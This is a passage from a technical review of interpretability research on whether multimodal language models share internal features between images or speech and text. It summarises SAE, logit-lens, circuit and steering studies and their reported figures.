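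Vision and language models also share some structure before anyone connects them. *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (2026) tests whether a vision model and a language model, trained separately, place the same items near each other. If a beach photograph's nearest neighbours in the vision model are other beach scenes, the nearest neighbours of its caption in the language model should be the captions of those scenes. The agreement score was slightly above 0.3, compared with about 0.5 for two models of the same modality. An adapter that connects a vision model to a language model could therefore produce some similarity between images and captions by lining up structures that already exist.

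The same study found that shorter captions lowered the agreement between images and text, but the ranking of the models hardly changed. Wu and colleagues used brief captions for their photographs but full professional translations for their sentences. Part of the gap between their image and language results may therefore come from what the captions leave out.

Research on languages has moved on from asking whether the middle layers are shared. *Cross-Lingual Alignment for Decoder-Only Models using MoE Routers* (2026) treats this sharing as established and tries to increase it, while noting that stronger alignment can make a model lose information specific to a language or culture. For images, researchers are still working out whether similar vectors mean similar processing. *Same Task, Different Circuits* (2025) addresses this by giving a model the same task, such as counting, in pictures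 and in text, and comparing the components it needs for each.

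## Images: what is shared with text

Researchers have found clear examples of features that respond both to a word and to a drawing made of text, such as ASCII art or SVG code. Whether features respond to both a word and a photograph depends heavily on the model, the layer and the tool.

### Faces made of characters and code

In *Visual Features Across Modalities*, a preliminary note from Anthropic, Tarng, Goel and Kauvar (2025) looked for features that respond to the parts of a drawing. They had Claude draw smiley faces in ASCII and SVG, removed every comment and label, and recorded which SAE features were active in Claude 3.5 Haiku. One feature was active on the eyes in both drawings and on prose about eyes in several languages. They found similar features for mouths, ears, dogs and cats, in models from Claude 3.5 Haiku to Claude Sonnet 4.5.

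The eyes in the ASCII face are "@" signs, which usually have nothing to do with eyes. An "@" alone did not activate the feature, but an "@" after the top two lines of a head did. In SVG, a small circle activated the feature once a larger circle for the face came before it. When the researchers moved the eyes above the rest of the drawing, the activity disappeared, even though the rest of the face still followed. This is expected, because attention in these models draws only on earlier tokens.

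In an SVG drawing of a dog, the "eyes" feature also responded to the ears and nose, and a "mouth and lips" feature responded most to one of the jowls. When the researchers moved the mouth's curves away from the eyes in the code, the mouth feature responded most to the dog's red collar, a rounded rectangle. They could not tell whether the collar's shape or its position caused this. In another dog, drawn by a person, no nose feature was active until the researchers moved the nose's code to after the eyes. These features evidently respond to what a shape probably represents, given the drawing so far.

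Tarng and colleagues also changed features while Sonnet 4.5 was drawing. They gave the model the code for a smiling face and asked for a simple drawing in a similar style. They chose features that were active on ordinary sentences about things such as smiles and cats. Pushing a "say smile" feature below zero gave the new face a frown, and a weaker push gave it a straight mouth. Changing the same feature also turned an ASCII smile into a frown. Strengthening a "say cat" feature added ears, whiskers and a muzzle.

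These features pass two of the tests used for languages: they are active on matching content, and changing them alters the output as expected. But they are shared between formats of text. SVG files often contain labels such as "left eye", so a model can learn what the code means much as it learns a foreign word. The code also divides the drawing into separate shapes. A photograph has no such labels or divisions, so features for eyes in SVG code provide little evidence about how a model processes pixels.

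### One direction or two

In the best-known early example, from 2024, Anthropic found that a Golden Gate Bridge feature in Claude 3 Sonnet responded to pictures of the bridge as well as to text about it. A few striking features don't establish that such sharing is common, and researchers have since examined whether models normally represent a concept with the same direction for images and text.

*Same Concept, Different Directions* measured this in CLIP and three similar models. CLIP has an image encoder and a text encoder, which OpenAI trained to give a picture and its caption similar vectors. Many multimodal language models use its image encoder. The researchers trained one SAE on image vectors and another on caption vectors, so that each SAE's features only had to fit one kind of vector. For each of 65 object categories, they found the feature in each SAE that best picked out the category,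 then compared the two features' directions.

The average cosine similarity was 0.489, which corresponds to an angle of about 61 degrees. Unrelated directions are about 90 degrees apart. Features from two SAEs trained on the same modality were closer together, so the gap isn't just the usual variation between SAEs.

A similarity of 0.489 is compatible with a partly shared representation. Suppose that the image direction for "dog" is s + a and the text direction is s + b, where s is common to both, a belongs to images and b belongs to text. If these parts are at right angles and both directions have length 1, then

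cosine similarity = (s + a)·(s + b) = |s|²

On this account, images and text share about half of each direction's squared length. Whether the model has one dog direction or two then depends partly on how we describe it, but an SAE has to represent it as one or the other.

### How a dictionary splits or merges a concept

When a concept has one direction in text and another in images, an SAE with enough features will normally learn a separate feature for each. *Same Concept, Different Directions* proves that this gives the smallest error when features are rarely active. A count of shared features then does not include the concept.

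If the SAE must use one feature for both, the best compromise lies halfway between the two directions. Let ρ be their cosine similarity. The share of the concept's squared strength that the SAE then fails to capture is

loss = 1 − (1 + ρ)/2 = (1 − ρ)/2

For ρ = 0.489, this is about 26%. Some researchers accept such a loss because they want an SAE that uses the same features for a picture and its caption, so they add a reward for doing so during training. In an idealised case with a single concept and one particular reward, the SAE keeps two features if the weight of the reward is below

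2(1 − ρ)/(1 + ρ)

and merges them above it. For ρ = 0.489, the threshold is about 0.69. A researcher who sets the weight to 0.6 would find no shared feature, and one who sets it to 0.8 would find one, in exactly the same model.

An SAE whose dictionary is too small can also create shared features. When it has fewer features than there are directions, it merges directions that lie close together. These directions may represent the same concept in images and text, or two different concepts.

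The researchers' own solution was to train separate SAEs for images and captions, then match their features by how often they were active on the same image-caption pairs. When the matched features were used to find a picture's caption, the correct caption ranked first for 16.0% of pictures, compared with 6.1% for a single SAE trained on both. Matching only renumbers the features, so the single SAE must have missed many correspondences between images and captions.

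A different way of choosing features also reveals more sharing. A standard SAE chooses all the active features for a vector at once. *From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025) introduces an SAE based on matching pursuit, which chooses the feature that fits best, subtracts its contribution from the vector and repeats the process on what is left. The study gives each feature a modality score,

score = average activity on images / (average activity on images + average activity on text)

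A score near 1 means the feature responds to images, and a score near 0 means it responds to text. On CLIP's vectors for photographs and captions, most features from standard SAEs scored close to 0 or 1. The matching-pursuit SAE had many more features with scores in between, and the results were similar for three other models.

The study suggests that the first few choices account for what is specific to images or to captions, leaving a remainder that is more alike in the two. This fits the idea that each direction has a common part, since subtracting a or b leaves s. But the score measures only how active a feature is. A feature that responded to skateboards in photographs and to dogs in captions could score 0.5, so the middling scores don't prove that the features have the same meaning in both.

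### Active on both, but with the same meaning?

In *When Structured Sparse Autoencoders Learn Consistent Concepts Across Modalities*, Liao, Yang and Wei (2026) tested whether features in Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a multimodal language model, have consistent meanings across images and text. For each feature, one AI model described the parts of images that activated it. A second model summarised those descriptions, separately summarised the text that activated the feature, and judged whether the two summaries were consistent. They did this for a standard SAE and for their own structured SAE, which they trained to keep each feature to one coherent region of an image.

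| Layer | Standard SAE: respond to both | Of these, consistent | Structured SAE: respond to both | Of these, consistent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 77.2% | 29.4% | 72.1% | 33.7% |
| 10 | 77.0% | 32.7% | 48.2% | 36.6% |
| 15 | 68.1% | 32.2% | 40.4% | 34.8% |
| 20 | 65.6% | 30.8% | 54.9% | 31.9% |

With the standard SAE, about 70% of the features that the AI models could describe responded to both images and text, but only about 30% of those had consistent meanings. This means that only 20–25% responded to both with a consistent meaning. The other features' meanings can differ greatly between images and text. For example, one feature from the structured SAE responded to pugs in images and to the word "umpire" in text.

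The structured SAE also lowered the share of features at layer 15 that responded to both modalities, from 68.1% to 40.4%, although the model was the same. The share that responded to both and were also consistent fell from about 22% to 14%.

In *Extraction and Analysis of Multimodal Concepts in Vision Language Models*, Lanza, Lee and Wermter (2026) found a much lower figure for LLaVA-NeXT-8B. They examined the first 5,000 of about 131,000 SAE features at layer 24 and classified 2,291 as textual, 470 as visual and 132 as multimodal, which is about 5% of the classified features. Only 249 features had both image and text descriptions, and they counted one of these as multimodal if two separate models rated the similarity of its descriptions above 0.8. The result depends heavily on this threshold. Lowering it to 0.7 raised the count to 223 (90% of the 249 features), and raising it to 0.9 cut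 the count to 23 (9%).

Even the descriptions were not fully independent. The AI model that wrote them received the accompanying question and answer when describing image regions, and the accompanying image when describing text. This probably improved the descriptions, but it also gave them more in common.

The SAE's training data matter too. *Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control* (2026) took SAEs trained on a language model and adapted them to a multimodal version of it. Training on text tokens alone kept the SAEs' directions close to the original ones, while training on image tokens moved them more, especially in the early layers. An SAE trained on text may therefore fit image vectors badly, and one adapted to images may lose the text features that researchers wanted to look for.

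### When image vectors start to fit text features

One way to avoid this problem is to leave the language model unchanged. In *How Visual Representations Map to Language Feature Space in Multimodal LLMs*, Venhoff, Khakzar and colleagues (2025) connected CLIP's image encoder to Gemma-2-2B and trained only a simple adapter between them. Existing SAEs for Gemma's text activity could then provide a fixed set of text features.

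At each of the 26 layers, the researchers measured how accurately the text SAE reconstructed the image vectors and how many features it needed. They also asked GPT-4o whether any of the labels of the three most active features matched something in the picture. All three measures approached their values for text at around layer 18. The language model therefore reused text features for pictures, as one would expect if it could not change, but only after about two-thirds of its layers.

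This late match turns out not to be inevitable. Kravets, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Transfer from Language to Vision via Sparse Autoencoders*, found it in Gemma models, but in Llama-3.1-8B the image vectors did not come to fit the text features even in later layers. They then trained adapters with an additional goal:

total loss = error in predicting the text + error of the text SAEs on the image vectors

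With this goal, image vectors fitted the text features from the start in every model tested, and the top features matched the contents of the picture about three times as often. The goal slightly reduced Gemma-2-2B's performance on most tests but improved Llama's. With an ordinary adapter, image vectors probably match text features late because training rewards only correct answers, not vectors that resemble text early on.

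Kravets and colleagues also changed features in chosen parts of a picture. In one example, they used a direction from the text SAE to change the vectors for the patches showing a dog, and the model described a running cat instead. Such edits were 35% better at removing objects and 47% better at replacing them than the best edits using directions from image encoders. This is direct evidence that text features can control how a model interprets a picture, though the researchers had trained this model's adapter for that purpose.

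Whether a feature is active on the object it represents depends on the image encoder. With Gemma-2-2B and DINOv2, the patch that most strongly activated an object's feature lay on that object 92.7% of the time. With CLIP, the figure was 20.1%, and a "cat" feature might be active on the background. Tests that check each patch for the right word or feature could therefore understate how much images and text share in models that use CLIP.

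In *Line of Sight*, Rajaram, Schwettmann and colleagues (2025) tested whether text directions work without special training. They studied LLaVA-Next 7B, whose developers had trained the language model itself on images. Human raters compared the images and text that activated a sample of SAE features and judged whether they matched. Most of the features were specific to one modality, but the share that matched increased with layer depth.

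The researchers then tried to make the model misidentify objects. Steering vectors made from pictures of two classes worked well. When the researchers steered a picture of hay bales on a farm towards "pizza", the model described a picnic, so it had kept the outdoor setting. Vectors made from the names of the two classes did no better than random vectors. Wu and colleagues had used word vectors to change Chameleon's answers about colours, but they had replaced the image vectors instead of adding to them.

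Rajaram and colleagues suggest that text-like features appear in the image tokens too late to be useful. Setting all the image vectors to zero after layer 12 had little effect on the coherence of the model's descriptions, so the model had apparently moved the image information it needed to the text tokens by then. Coherence is an indirect measure, though, because a coherent description can still be wrong. If the explanation is right, some of the sharing that SAEs detect in late image tokens may not affect the answer, and the text tokens that receive the image information would be a better place to look for sharing.

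### Circuits for pictures in Gemma

In *Circuit Tracing in Vision–Language Models*, Yang, Xiong and colleagues (2026) extended attribution graphs to pictures. They trained a transcoder for each of the 34 layers in Gemma-3-4B-it's language model, using plain text, captioned photographs and questions about images. The model's image encoder turns each picture into 256 vectors, and they traced how features on these vectors led to other features and finally to a word. To interpret a feature, they looked at the pictures and text that activated it most and at maps of the encoder's attention. They then grouped related features by hand.

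Features that combined what something looks like with what it means appeared only from about layer 20. Earlier features were mostly specific to one modality, and many of the visual ones responded to fine details such as textures or digits. Some high-level features still followed appearance more than category. For example, pictures of sea otters, seals and beavers activated some of the same features. A picture of Mars activated "space shuttle" features even though neither the picture nor the prompt suggested a shuttle. The researchers interpret this as an association within the visual features themselves.

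The model also seemed to do simple arithmetic partly with visual features. When a picture showed "1+2", the middle layers contained features for what the numeral 3 looks like. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot easily tell whether these features help compute the answer or merely represent it.

When the model was given a picture of a hand with six fingers, what it had learned about hands outweighed its features for counting. The encoder's output emphasised that the picture contained a hand, and features for hands strongly promoted "five". Features for six were hardly more active than those for unrelated numbers.

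To test the circuits, the researchers gave the model a picture of Mars with the text "This is the planet". They suppressed the visual features for Mars in the middle layers and switched on visual features for Earth, which they had found with a picture of Earth. Later features and the final answer changed to Earth.

The experiment shows that the visual features influence the answer, but it does not test whether images and text share features, because both sets of features came from pictures. In the study of antonyms in Claude, features for "hot" from an English prompt changed the answer to a French prompt. An equivalent test here would insert Earth features from a sentence while the model processes a picture of Mars. Yang and colleagues also made their changes in a version of Gemma with transcoders in place of its MLPs, whereas Lindsey and colleagues tested theirs in Claude itself.

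The finding about layer 20 is also less certain than it looks, because it comes from one model and from hand-annotated circuits. In the early layers, an especially large share of the transcoder features were almost never active, so a shared feature there would have been easier to miss.

### The same task in a picture and in words

*Same Task, Different Circuits* compared whole circuits in the models Qwen2-VL-7B, Pixtral-12B and Gemma-3-12B. It used five tasks, each with an image version and a text version. In the counting task, the model received either an image of several objects or a list such as "car flower banana", followed by the same question about how many bananas there were. The other tasks involved arithmetic, the order of coloured objects, facts about people and landmarks, and the mood of a scene.

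For each version, they estimated how much every attention head and MLP neuron contributed to the answer. The circuit was the smallest set of top-ranked components that reproduced more than 80% of the model's performance. They then measured overlap relative to random circuits of the same size:

adjusted overlap = (overlap − random overlap) / (1 − random overlap)

A score of 0 means no more overlap than chance, and 1 means identical circuits. The average was 0.18, but scores varied between the parts of the prompt.

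| Part of the prompt | Adjusted overlap | Effect of swapping components |
|---|---|---|
| Data (the picture or the text describing it) | About 0 | Performance fell to the level of random components |
| Question | 0.12 | Little change |
| Final token, where the answer begins | 0.38 | Little change |

The last column comes from a second test, in which the researchers replaced one part of the text circuit with the corresponding part of the image circuit, and vice versa. Swapping the part for the data destroyed the circuit's performance, but swapping the part for the question or the answer made little difference, even though the two circuits shared few components there.

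The low overlap for the question is surprising because its words are the same in both versions. The researchers conclude that different components do similar jobs. But if the image circuit's components can handle the question in the text version, they may have been contributing there too and just missed the cutoff. The overlap of 0.12 would then understate how much the model shares, as the count of features found in all three of Claude's pruned graphs probably did. The near-zero overlap for the data is more convincing because the swap also failed.

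Training on images early does not seem to remove the separation between the circuits for pictures and text. Gemma 3's language model was trained on images from the start, while Qwen2-VL was built from a finished text model, yet the circuits were largely separate in both.

All three models were usually more accurate on the text version of a task, and the researchers thought that late processing of images might be one reason. Image vectors gradually grew more similar to those for the equivalent text, but the similarity peaked only after the model had moved much of the information to later tokens. To test this, they ran the model on an image, copied the image vectors from a later layer, and put them into an earlier layer in a second run, so that the remaining layers could use the more text-like vectors from the start.

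This raised accuracy on pictures by an average of 4.6 percentage points and closed about 32% of the gap between pictures and text. The gains ranged from 17.8 points for Pixtral on the mood of a scene to 0.3 points for Qwen on facts about people and landmarks. The second run also gives the model more computation, which might help by itself, but when the researchers did the same with text prompts, the gains were smaller in about 79% of cases. They also searched for the best pair of layers, which can exaggerate a gain. Still, the improvement from supplying the matched vectors earlier is some of the best evidence that the late match reduces accuracy.

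### Compared with languages, stage by stage

| Stage | Two languages | Images and text |
|---|---|---|
| Input | Models join word pieces within the first 6–30% of layers | Image vectors fit text features about 60–70% of the way through two Gemma models, and not at all in a Llama model without special training |
| Middle | Most features respond to several languages | Some features are shared, but many still follow appearance |
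| Output | Late features select words in one language | The models answer only in text |

The input stage seems much longer for images, but the model may not spend those layers working on the picture. The results from PaliGemma and *LatentLens* suggest that image vectors may change little while the text vectors come to resemble them. Either way, a dictionary made from text at the same layer would not fit the image vectors until late in the model.

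Two results for Gemma 3 4B seem to conflict. Wybitul and colleagues found a match between images and text from layer 1, while Yang and colleagues found features that combined the two only from about layer 20. This may be partly because Wybitul and colleagues created pictures specifically to match the model's vectors for words, and ordinary photographs may not match as well. They also compared whole vectors, whereas the transcoders Yang and colleagues used describe only what the MLPs do with those vectors.

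Sharing increased steadily with depth in LLaVA-Next, but in the four layers of Qwen2.5-VL that Liao and colleagues studied, the proportion of features with consistent meanings stayed at around 20–25%. The two studies looked at different layers and defined sharing differently, so it isn't clear whether the models themselves differ.

The multimodal models in these studies produce only text, so a picture and a written description lead to the same kind of answer, and their circuits don't need to separate again near the output. This probably helps explain why image and text circuits overlapped most at the final token. None of these studies examined a model that also generates images.

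The difference also affects where models fail. Translation into a less common language often fails in the last layers, while a common problem with pictures seems to be that the information reaches a usable form too late.

### Does a larger model share more?

Nobody appears to have measured how many features multimodal language models of different sizes share between images and text. Anthropic compared two Claude models on features shared across languages, but there is no equivalent comparison for images and text. Tarng and colleagues found eye features in several Claude models, but they did not count the shared features in each model, and all their drawings were text.

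Kravets and colleagues report the closest result within a multimodal language model. When they used CLIP as the encoder, text features were active on the right objects more often with Gemma-2-9B than with Gemma-2-2B. They suggest that the match between images and text depends partly on the size of the language model, but with DINOv2 as the encoder, the locations were accurate for every language model they tried. They measured where features are active, not how many are shared.

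*Reading Between the Layers* (2026) compares vision encoders with 300 million, 2 billion and 7 billion parameters. A vision encoder takes only pixels as input, so any text it processes is a picture of writing. In the two smaller encoders, the ability to recognise text improved in the middle layers and then declined, while the largest kept it in the later layers. Among encoders trained without captions or labels, only the largest showed clear transfer between text and images. This is an effect of scale, but it concerns how an encoder learns to read, before any language model is involved.

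Other studies compare separate models. *Words That Make Language Models Perceive* (2025) prompts language models trained only on text to imagine seeing or hearing what a caption describes. With the right prompt, larger models' representations of the captions were more similar to vision encoders' representations of the pictures. Their representations for "see" and "hear" prompts were also further apart.

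*Back into Plato's Cave* (2026) tests whether a language model and a vision model agree about which items are most alike. With about a thousand items, stronger language models agreed more with vision models. In a collection that small, though, the nearest match to a beach scene may simply be the only other beach. In larger collections, the nearest matches were closer but usually differed between the two models, and the trend persisted only in a coarse version of the test that counts many neighbours at once.

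Agreement between separate models is also different from sharing features within one model. Two models can arrange dogs, cats and beaches in the same way without sharing any features, and a large model could resemble a vision encoder more closely and still use separate features for words and pictures. A direct test could start with Gemma 3 4B and 12B, which both accept images. Researchers would train comparable dictionaries on the two models and check which features keep the same meaning in photographs and captions, using mismatched pairs as a baseline.

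## Speech and sound: what is shared with text

Speech is a closer parallel to a second language than images are, because a recording of a sentence has the same words in the same order as the written version. Some models also produce speech, so researchers can compare their speech output stage with the stage that turns a concept into French.

The parallel between speech and text isn't exact. A spoken word usually takes up several tokens, and nothing marks where the next word starts. A recording also has a voice, an accent and a mood, which the written sentence lacks.

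### From speech to text and back to speech

Sternberg, Maimon and Adi (2026), in *Interleaved Speech Language Models Latently Work In Text*, studied models that take in speech and continue it. Their main example was Llama-3.2-3B, a 28-layer text model from Meta, trained further on speech, text and sequences that interleave the two. Recordings are converted into codes from a set of 500, which are added to the model's vocabulary alongside its text tokens. In an interleaved sequence, "the monkey climbed" might appear as text, the next few words as speech codes, and "tree" as text again. Each word appears in only one form, so the model never receives a recording paired with its transcript. It is trained only to predict the next token.

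The researchers applied the logit lens at the speech tokens and compared the total probability of all text tokens with that of all speech tokens. Speech tokens dominated in layers 0 to 2, text tokens in layers 3 to 25, and speech tokens again in layers 26 to 28. This looks like the three stages found for languages. With written input, text tokens dominated throughout.

The totals are biased towards text, however, because the model has about 128,000 text tokens and only 500 speech tokens. If the lens made every token equally likely, text would still get 99.6% of the probability. Sternberg and colleagues found the same pattern when they counted only the 200 most likely tokens, but 200 tokens picked at random would include fewer than one speech token on average. The totals show that the middle layers have moved away from speech tokens, but they don't show that those layers contain the right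 words.

The researchers had a synthetic voice read 282 short prompts, each with one obvious completion, such as "The capital of France is". They used three methods to search for the written form of each spoken word. The logit lens ranks output tokens. The latent lens ranks words by how closely the model's vectors for them in written text match the speech vector. The linear probe is a simple classifier that they trained to identify the word from the speech vector. They repeated the search on 2,100 recordings of natural speech from seven collections, which include audiobooks, talks and parliamentary debates.

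| Method | Spoken word, prompts | Spoken word, natural speech | Next word, prompts | Next word, natural speech |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit lens | 61.9% | 71.7% | 23.9% | 27.1% |
| Latent lens | 68.1% | 40.3% | 41.2% | 20.0% |
| Linear probe | 87.7% | 89.4% | 30.6% | 57.4% |

A word counted as recovered if it was among the top ten candidates at any of its speech tokens, in any layer. This rule is generous because a typical word covers six speech tokens, which gives it about 170 chances to reach a top ten over 28 layers. The researchers therefore applied the same rule to other words of similar frequency. On the prompts, these control words counted as recovered 14.8% of the time with the latent lens and 9.3% with the probe, far below the figures for the correct words. When they checked only the last speech token of each word, the logit lens still recovered 33.9% of the words.

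Five of the seven collections were in the models' training data, but this doesn't seem to explain the results. The latent lens recovered more words from the two new collections (76.3% and 68.3%) than from any of the other five. The probe has the highest scores but is the weakest evidence of text, because it can learn in training to recognise a word by its sound. The two lenses work only if the speech vector lies close to the written word.

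The written word often forms gradually as the sound arrives. The logit lens gives "why" before "white", "king" before "kingdom" and "pack" before "Pakistan". It also gives some words that sound similar, such as "line" for "lime". The same layers contain predictions of what comes next. For "The capital of the United Kingdom is", "London" appeared in the middle layers although the recording didn't include it. Across the prompts, the right answer reached the top ten 41.6% of the time. *Overcoming State Inertia in Full-Duplex Spoken Language Models via Activation Steering* (2026) has a similar example from a model that can listen and speak at once, where the middle layers already decoded to "cons" when the user had said "pros and".

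### Which training produces the hidden transcript

Sternberg and colleagues also trained their own versions of Llama, with the same architecture and number of steps but different starting points and data. The table gives the share of words that the logit lens recovered on the prompts.

| Starting point | Training data | Interleaved share | Spoken word | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text model (official version) | Speech, text, interleaved | 1/3 | 61.9% | 41.6% |
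| Text model | Speech, text, interleaved | 1/3 | 48.8% | 26.4% |
| Text model | Speech, text, interleaved | 2/3 | 49.1% | 24.0% |
| Text model | Speech, text, interleaved | 5/6 | 2.7% | 4.0% |
| Text model | Speech, text | None | 3.8% | 0.0% |
| Text model | Speech | None | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| Random values | Speech, text | None | 5.8% | 4.8% |
| Random values | Speech, text, interleaved | 1/3 | 2.2% | 7.2% |

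The first two models are built in much the same way, so the 13-point gap between them gives some idea of how much versions can differ. The gap between the top three models and the rest is far larger. It is even clearer when only first-place words count, with the top three scoring 27% to 37% and the others 0.2% or less.

The results support the prediction that interleaving speech and text increases sharing. Training one model on both was not enough, but adding interleaved sequences raised recovery from 3.8% to 48.8% in models that started from the same text model.

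The role of text pretraining is less certain. Interleaving didn't help the models that started from random values, which fits the idea that speech attaches to existing text features. But these models were trained on only about 1.3 billion tokens (20,000 steps of 32 sequences of 2,048 tokens), whereas Llama was originally trained on trillions. They had probably learned little written English, so speech had few text features to attach to. The experiment shows that starting from a well-trained text model helps, but it doesn't show that text has to come first.

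The collapse at five-sixths is harder to explain. Sternberg and colleagues suggest the model may have had too little ordinary speech and text in its training. There was also only one model per mixture, so a second attempt might turn out differently. And they compared these models only with the logit lens, so a low score means only that the words are not readable as text. The model could still represent them in directions the lens misses.

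Models with more readable transcripts were also more accurate on spoken facts. A model got a prompt right if it gave the true completion a higher probability than a false one, such as a yellow banana rather than a red one. Across models, accuracy had a rank correlation of 0.70 with recovery of the spoken word and 0.65 with recovery of the next word.

This correlation could have another explanation. Text pretraining teaches a model the facts as well as the written words, so a model without it would do badly on both measures even if the hidden transcript played no part in recall. A better test would be to suppress the written word in the middle layers and check whether the model still gets the fact right.

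### A transcript or a concept?

The middle layers could be a neutral space even if they look like text, because the logit lens can only list tokens. The same problem arises in the dispute over English. However, the lens's mistakes suggest that the model is transcribing speech. They involve words that sound alike but have unrelated meanings, such as "lime" and "line" or "Pakistan" and "pack", which we would not expect if the middle layers represented only meaning. The model seems to assemble written words from sounds, much as it assembles "contraire" from "contr" and "aire".

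Billa (2026), in *The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis*, argues that models which take in speech and answer in text mostly work by transcribing the speech. One test compared such a model, Ultravox, with a two-step system in which a speech recogniser writes a transcript and the Llama model used in Ultravox reads it. When both systems put a news story under the wrong topic, they chose the same wrong topic 96% of the time. But the shared Llama model could make the same mistakes whether the speech reached it as a transcript or as concepts.

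Billa also edited nine layers of Ultravox and Qwen2-Audio to remove directions that predict the spoken text. Accuracy fell to almost zero on every task, while removing the same number of random directions lowered Ultravox's accuracy on news topics by only 4 percentage points. Guessing among the four topics should give 25%, so the models had probably stopped giving usable answers. The removal also affected the tokens they were writing, so it may have damaged their ability to write an answer, regardless of how they represented the speech internally.

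Billa also gave the readable transcript, the words that the logit lens found in a late layer of Ultravox, to a separate copy of Llama. On news topics, the copy's answers nearly always matched Ultravox's. When judging whether a film review was positive or negative, the copy was right 51.3% of the time, about the same as guessing, while Ultravox was right 84.2% of the time. Ultravox must therefore use information that the lens doesn't pick up.

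There is also evidence that sound and text share something closer to concepts. In *Can We Read the Mind of an Audio LLM?*, Fan, Li and colleagues (2026) applied the logit lens to Alibaba's Qwen3-Omni while it processed recordings with English questions. Of the top words at the audio tokens in the middle layers, 52.6% were English and 38.5% Chinese. One music clip produced "music", "música", "Musik" and the Chinese word for music. That Chinese word was the top word at some point in 30% of music clips but only 6% of other clips, so the lens wasn't simply returning common Chinese tokens.

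A plain transcript of English speech would not be partly in Chinese, and music has nothing to transcribe. But the concepts need not be neutral between languages. A model trained heavily on English and Chinese might represent them in a way that leans towards both.

Fan and colleagues also changed only the sound, keeping the written question and answer options the same. In the middle layers, the right answer ranked highest of the four for 40.0% of real recordings, 32.2% of mismatched ones and 21.8% of silent ones. The sound therefore affects what the lens finds, although the gap between real and mismatched recordings is modest. In a small test of whether the model uses this information, they copied middle-layer activity at the audio tokens from a run with sound into a run without it. This restored the right answer for nine of ten clips. Copying activity from the last fifth of the layers restored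 none, presumably because the model had already moved the information to other tokens.

A transcript also can't capture tone of voice. Lin and colleagues found neurons that respond both to an angry voice and to the sentence "The speaker feels angry." When they replaced "angry" with "furious", they found largely the same neurons, so these neurons seem to represent the emotion rather than one particular word.

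A model could turn speech into written words and then use the features that those words normally activate. If it worked strictly in that order, the spoken word should become readable before the next word does, but Sternberg and colleagues found no consistent order. The conversion is also incomplete, since models still tend to handle speech less well than text. *Do Spoken Language Models Hear Speech as They Read Text?* (2026) attributes part of this gap to the different lengths of speech and text sequences. It proposes matching the speech sequence's length to the text's before training the model to align the two.

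### Recognising and choosing a language

Speech and text might also share the neurons that identify a language. *Generation-Step-Aware Framework for Cross-Modal Representation and Control* (Nakai, Suresh and Demberg, 2026) listed the 1,000 neurons that best identified each of five languages, once from speech and once from text. In Qwen2-Audio, 45–47% of the neurons were on both a speech list and a text list, almost always for the same language. In SeamlessM4T, a translation model from Meta, the figure was 5–7%, lower than the 14–15% for random neurons.

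One possible reason is that Qwen2-Audio's speech encoder came from a model trained to transcribe speech, while SeamlessM4T's encoder was first trained on speech alone. The two models differ in many other ways, so the comparison can't show whether this is the cause.

Control over the output language carried over better from speech to text. Nakai and colleagues found neurons that affect which language SeamlessM4T writes when it transcribes speech. When they set these neurons to their typical values for Chinese while the model repeated German text, about 32% of the output was in Chinese or Japanese characters. The same change produced 86% when the model transcribed German speech, and changing random neurons produced none. Both tasks end in written text, so this is evidence that speech and text inputs share an output stage. It doesn't show whether a model uses the same features to write French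 and to speak it.

### Features in a text-to-speech model

*Interpreting and Steering a Text-to-Speech Language Model with Sparse Autoencoders* comes closer to that question, because the model it studies, CosyVoice3, reads text and produces speech. The researchers trained SAEs with 16,384 features at several layers and found the 20 tokens on which each feature was most active. They classified a feature as audio if at least 80% of these were speech tokens, as text if at most 20% were, and as mixed otherwise.

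The share of mixed features peaked at 47.3% in layer 12 and fell to 4.1% by layer 20, where 74.3% of features were audio features. This roughly fits a model with shared middle layers followed by an output stage for speech. In the final layer, 83.1% were text features. The sequences that the researchers analysed at that layer were much shorter and consisted mainly of text, which may explain why text features dominated just before the model produced speech.

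A mixed feature doesn't necessarily represent the same thing in text and speech. An AI model wrote a label for each feature, then used the label to pick out new examples on which the feature was active. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, labels scored 0.921 for text features at layer 20, 0.653 for audio features, and only 0.558 for the 668 mixed features. A few mixed features were clear, such as one for the word "middle" in writing and in speech, and one for stutters and false starts in both. Many of the others may respond to unrelated things in text and speech. But some may be real matches despite the low score, because one-second clips are hard to label, as the audio score suggests.

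Some concepts had separate features for their written and spoken forms. Laughter, for example, had text features for its written markers and an audio feature for its sound. As with images, the SAE may have split a concept that the model represents in partly the same way across text and sound.

The researchers also changed three features at layer 20 while the model was producing speech. Strengthening one of them raised the probability of laughter given by a separate detector from 0.015 to 0.791. Changing another shifted the voice between male and female. Changing the third stretched the same words from about 4 seconds to 10.6 or shortened them to 2.8. The researchers made these changes only at speech tokens, so the results show that the features control speech but don't show whether text and speech share them. To test that, the researchers could insert a feature's values from written text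 at the speech tokens.

### Sounds without words

Non-speech sounds, such as a roar, have no transcript, so they test shared concepts more directly than speech does. Wu and colleagues found only small effects for such sounds in SALMONN. Fan and colleagues gave Qwen3-Omni a recording of a roar and found "lion" in the middle layers, and the model answered correctly. When they gave it only its own written description of the clip, "lion" hardly appeared and the model answered "wolf". The model had apparently reached the concept of a lion directly from the sound, without first describing it in words.

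Lin and colleagues have the best evidence that models rely on features shared between sound and text. They switched off neurons that respond both to animals' sounds and to written descriptions of them. In Audio Flamingo 3, switching off 984 neurons was enough to damage recognition of animal sounds, while accuracy on the other tasks didn't fall until 123,275 were off. In Qwen2.5-Omni, it took 1,745 neurons to damage recognition of animal sounds and 36,014 to reduce accuracy on the other tasks.

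Comparable evidence from dictionaries is missing. *Learning Interpretable Features in Audio Latent Spaces via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) used encoders that handle only sound, so it had no text features to compare. *AudioSAE* (2026) also applies SAEs to audio-processing models, and *AR&D* (2026) retrieves and describes concepts in audio language models. But describing a feature from the sounds that activate it doesn't show that matching text also activates it. No one appears to have counted the features that an audio language model shares between sounds and their written descriptions, as has been done for images in LLaVA and Qwen2.5-VL.

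### Does a larger model share more?

Nobody appears to have measured whether larger models share more features between speech and text. Models of about the same size can differ a lot. When Sternberg and colleagues applied the logit lens to the official Llama model, they recovered 61.9% of the spoken words in the prompts. They recovered only 32.9% from a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model.

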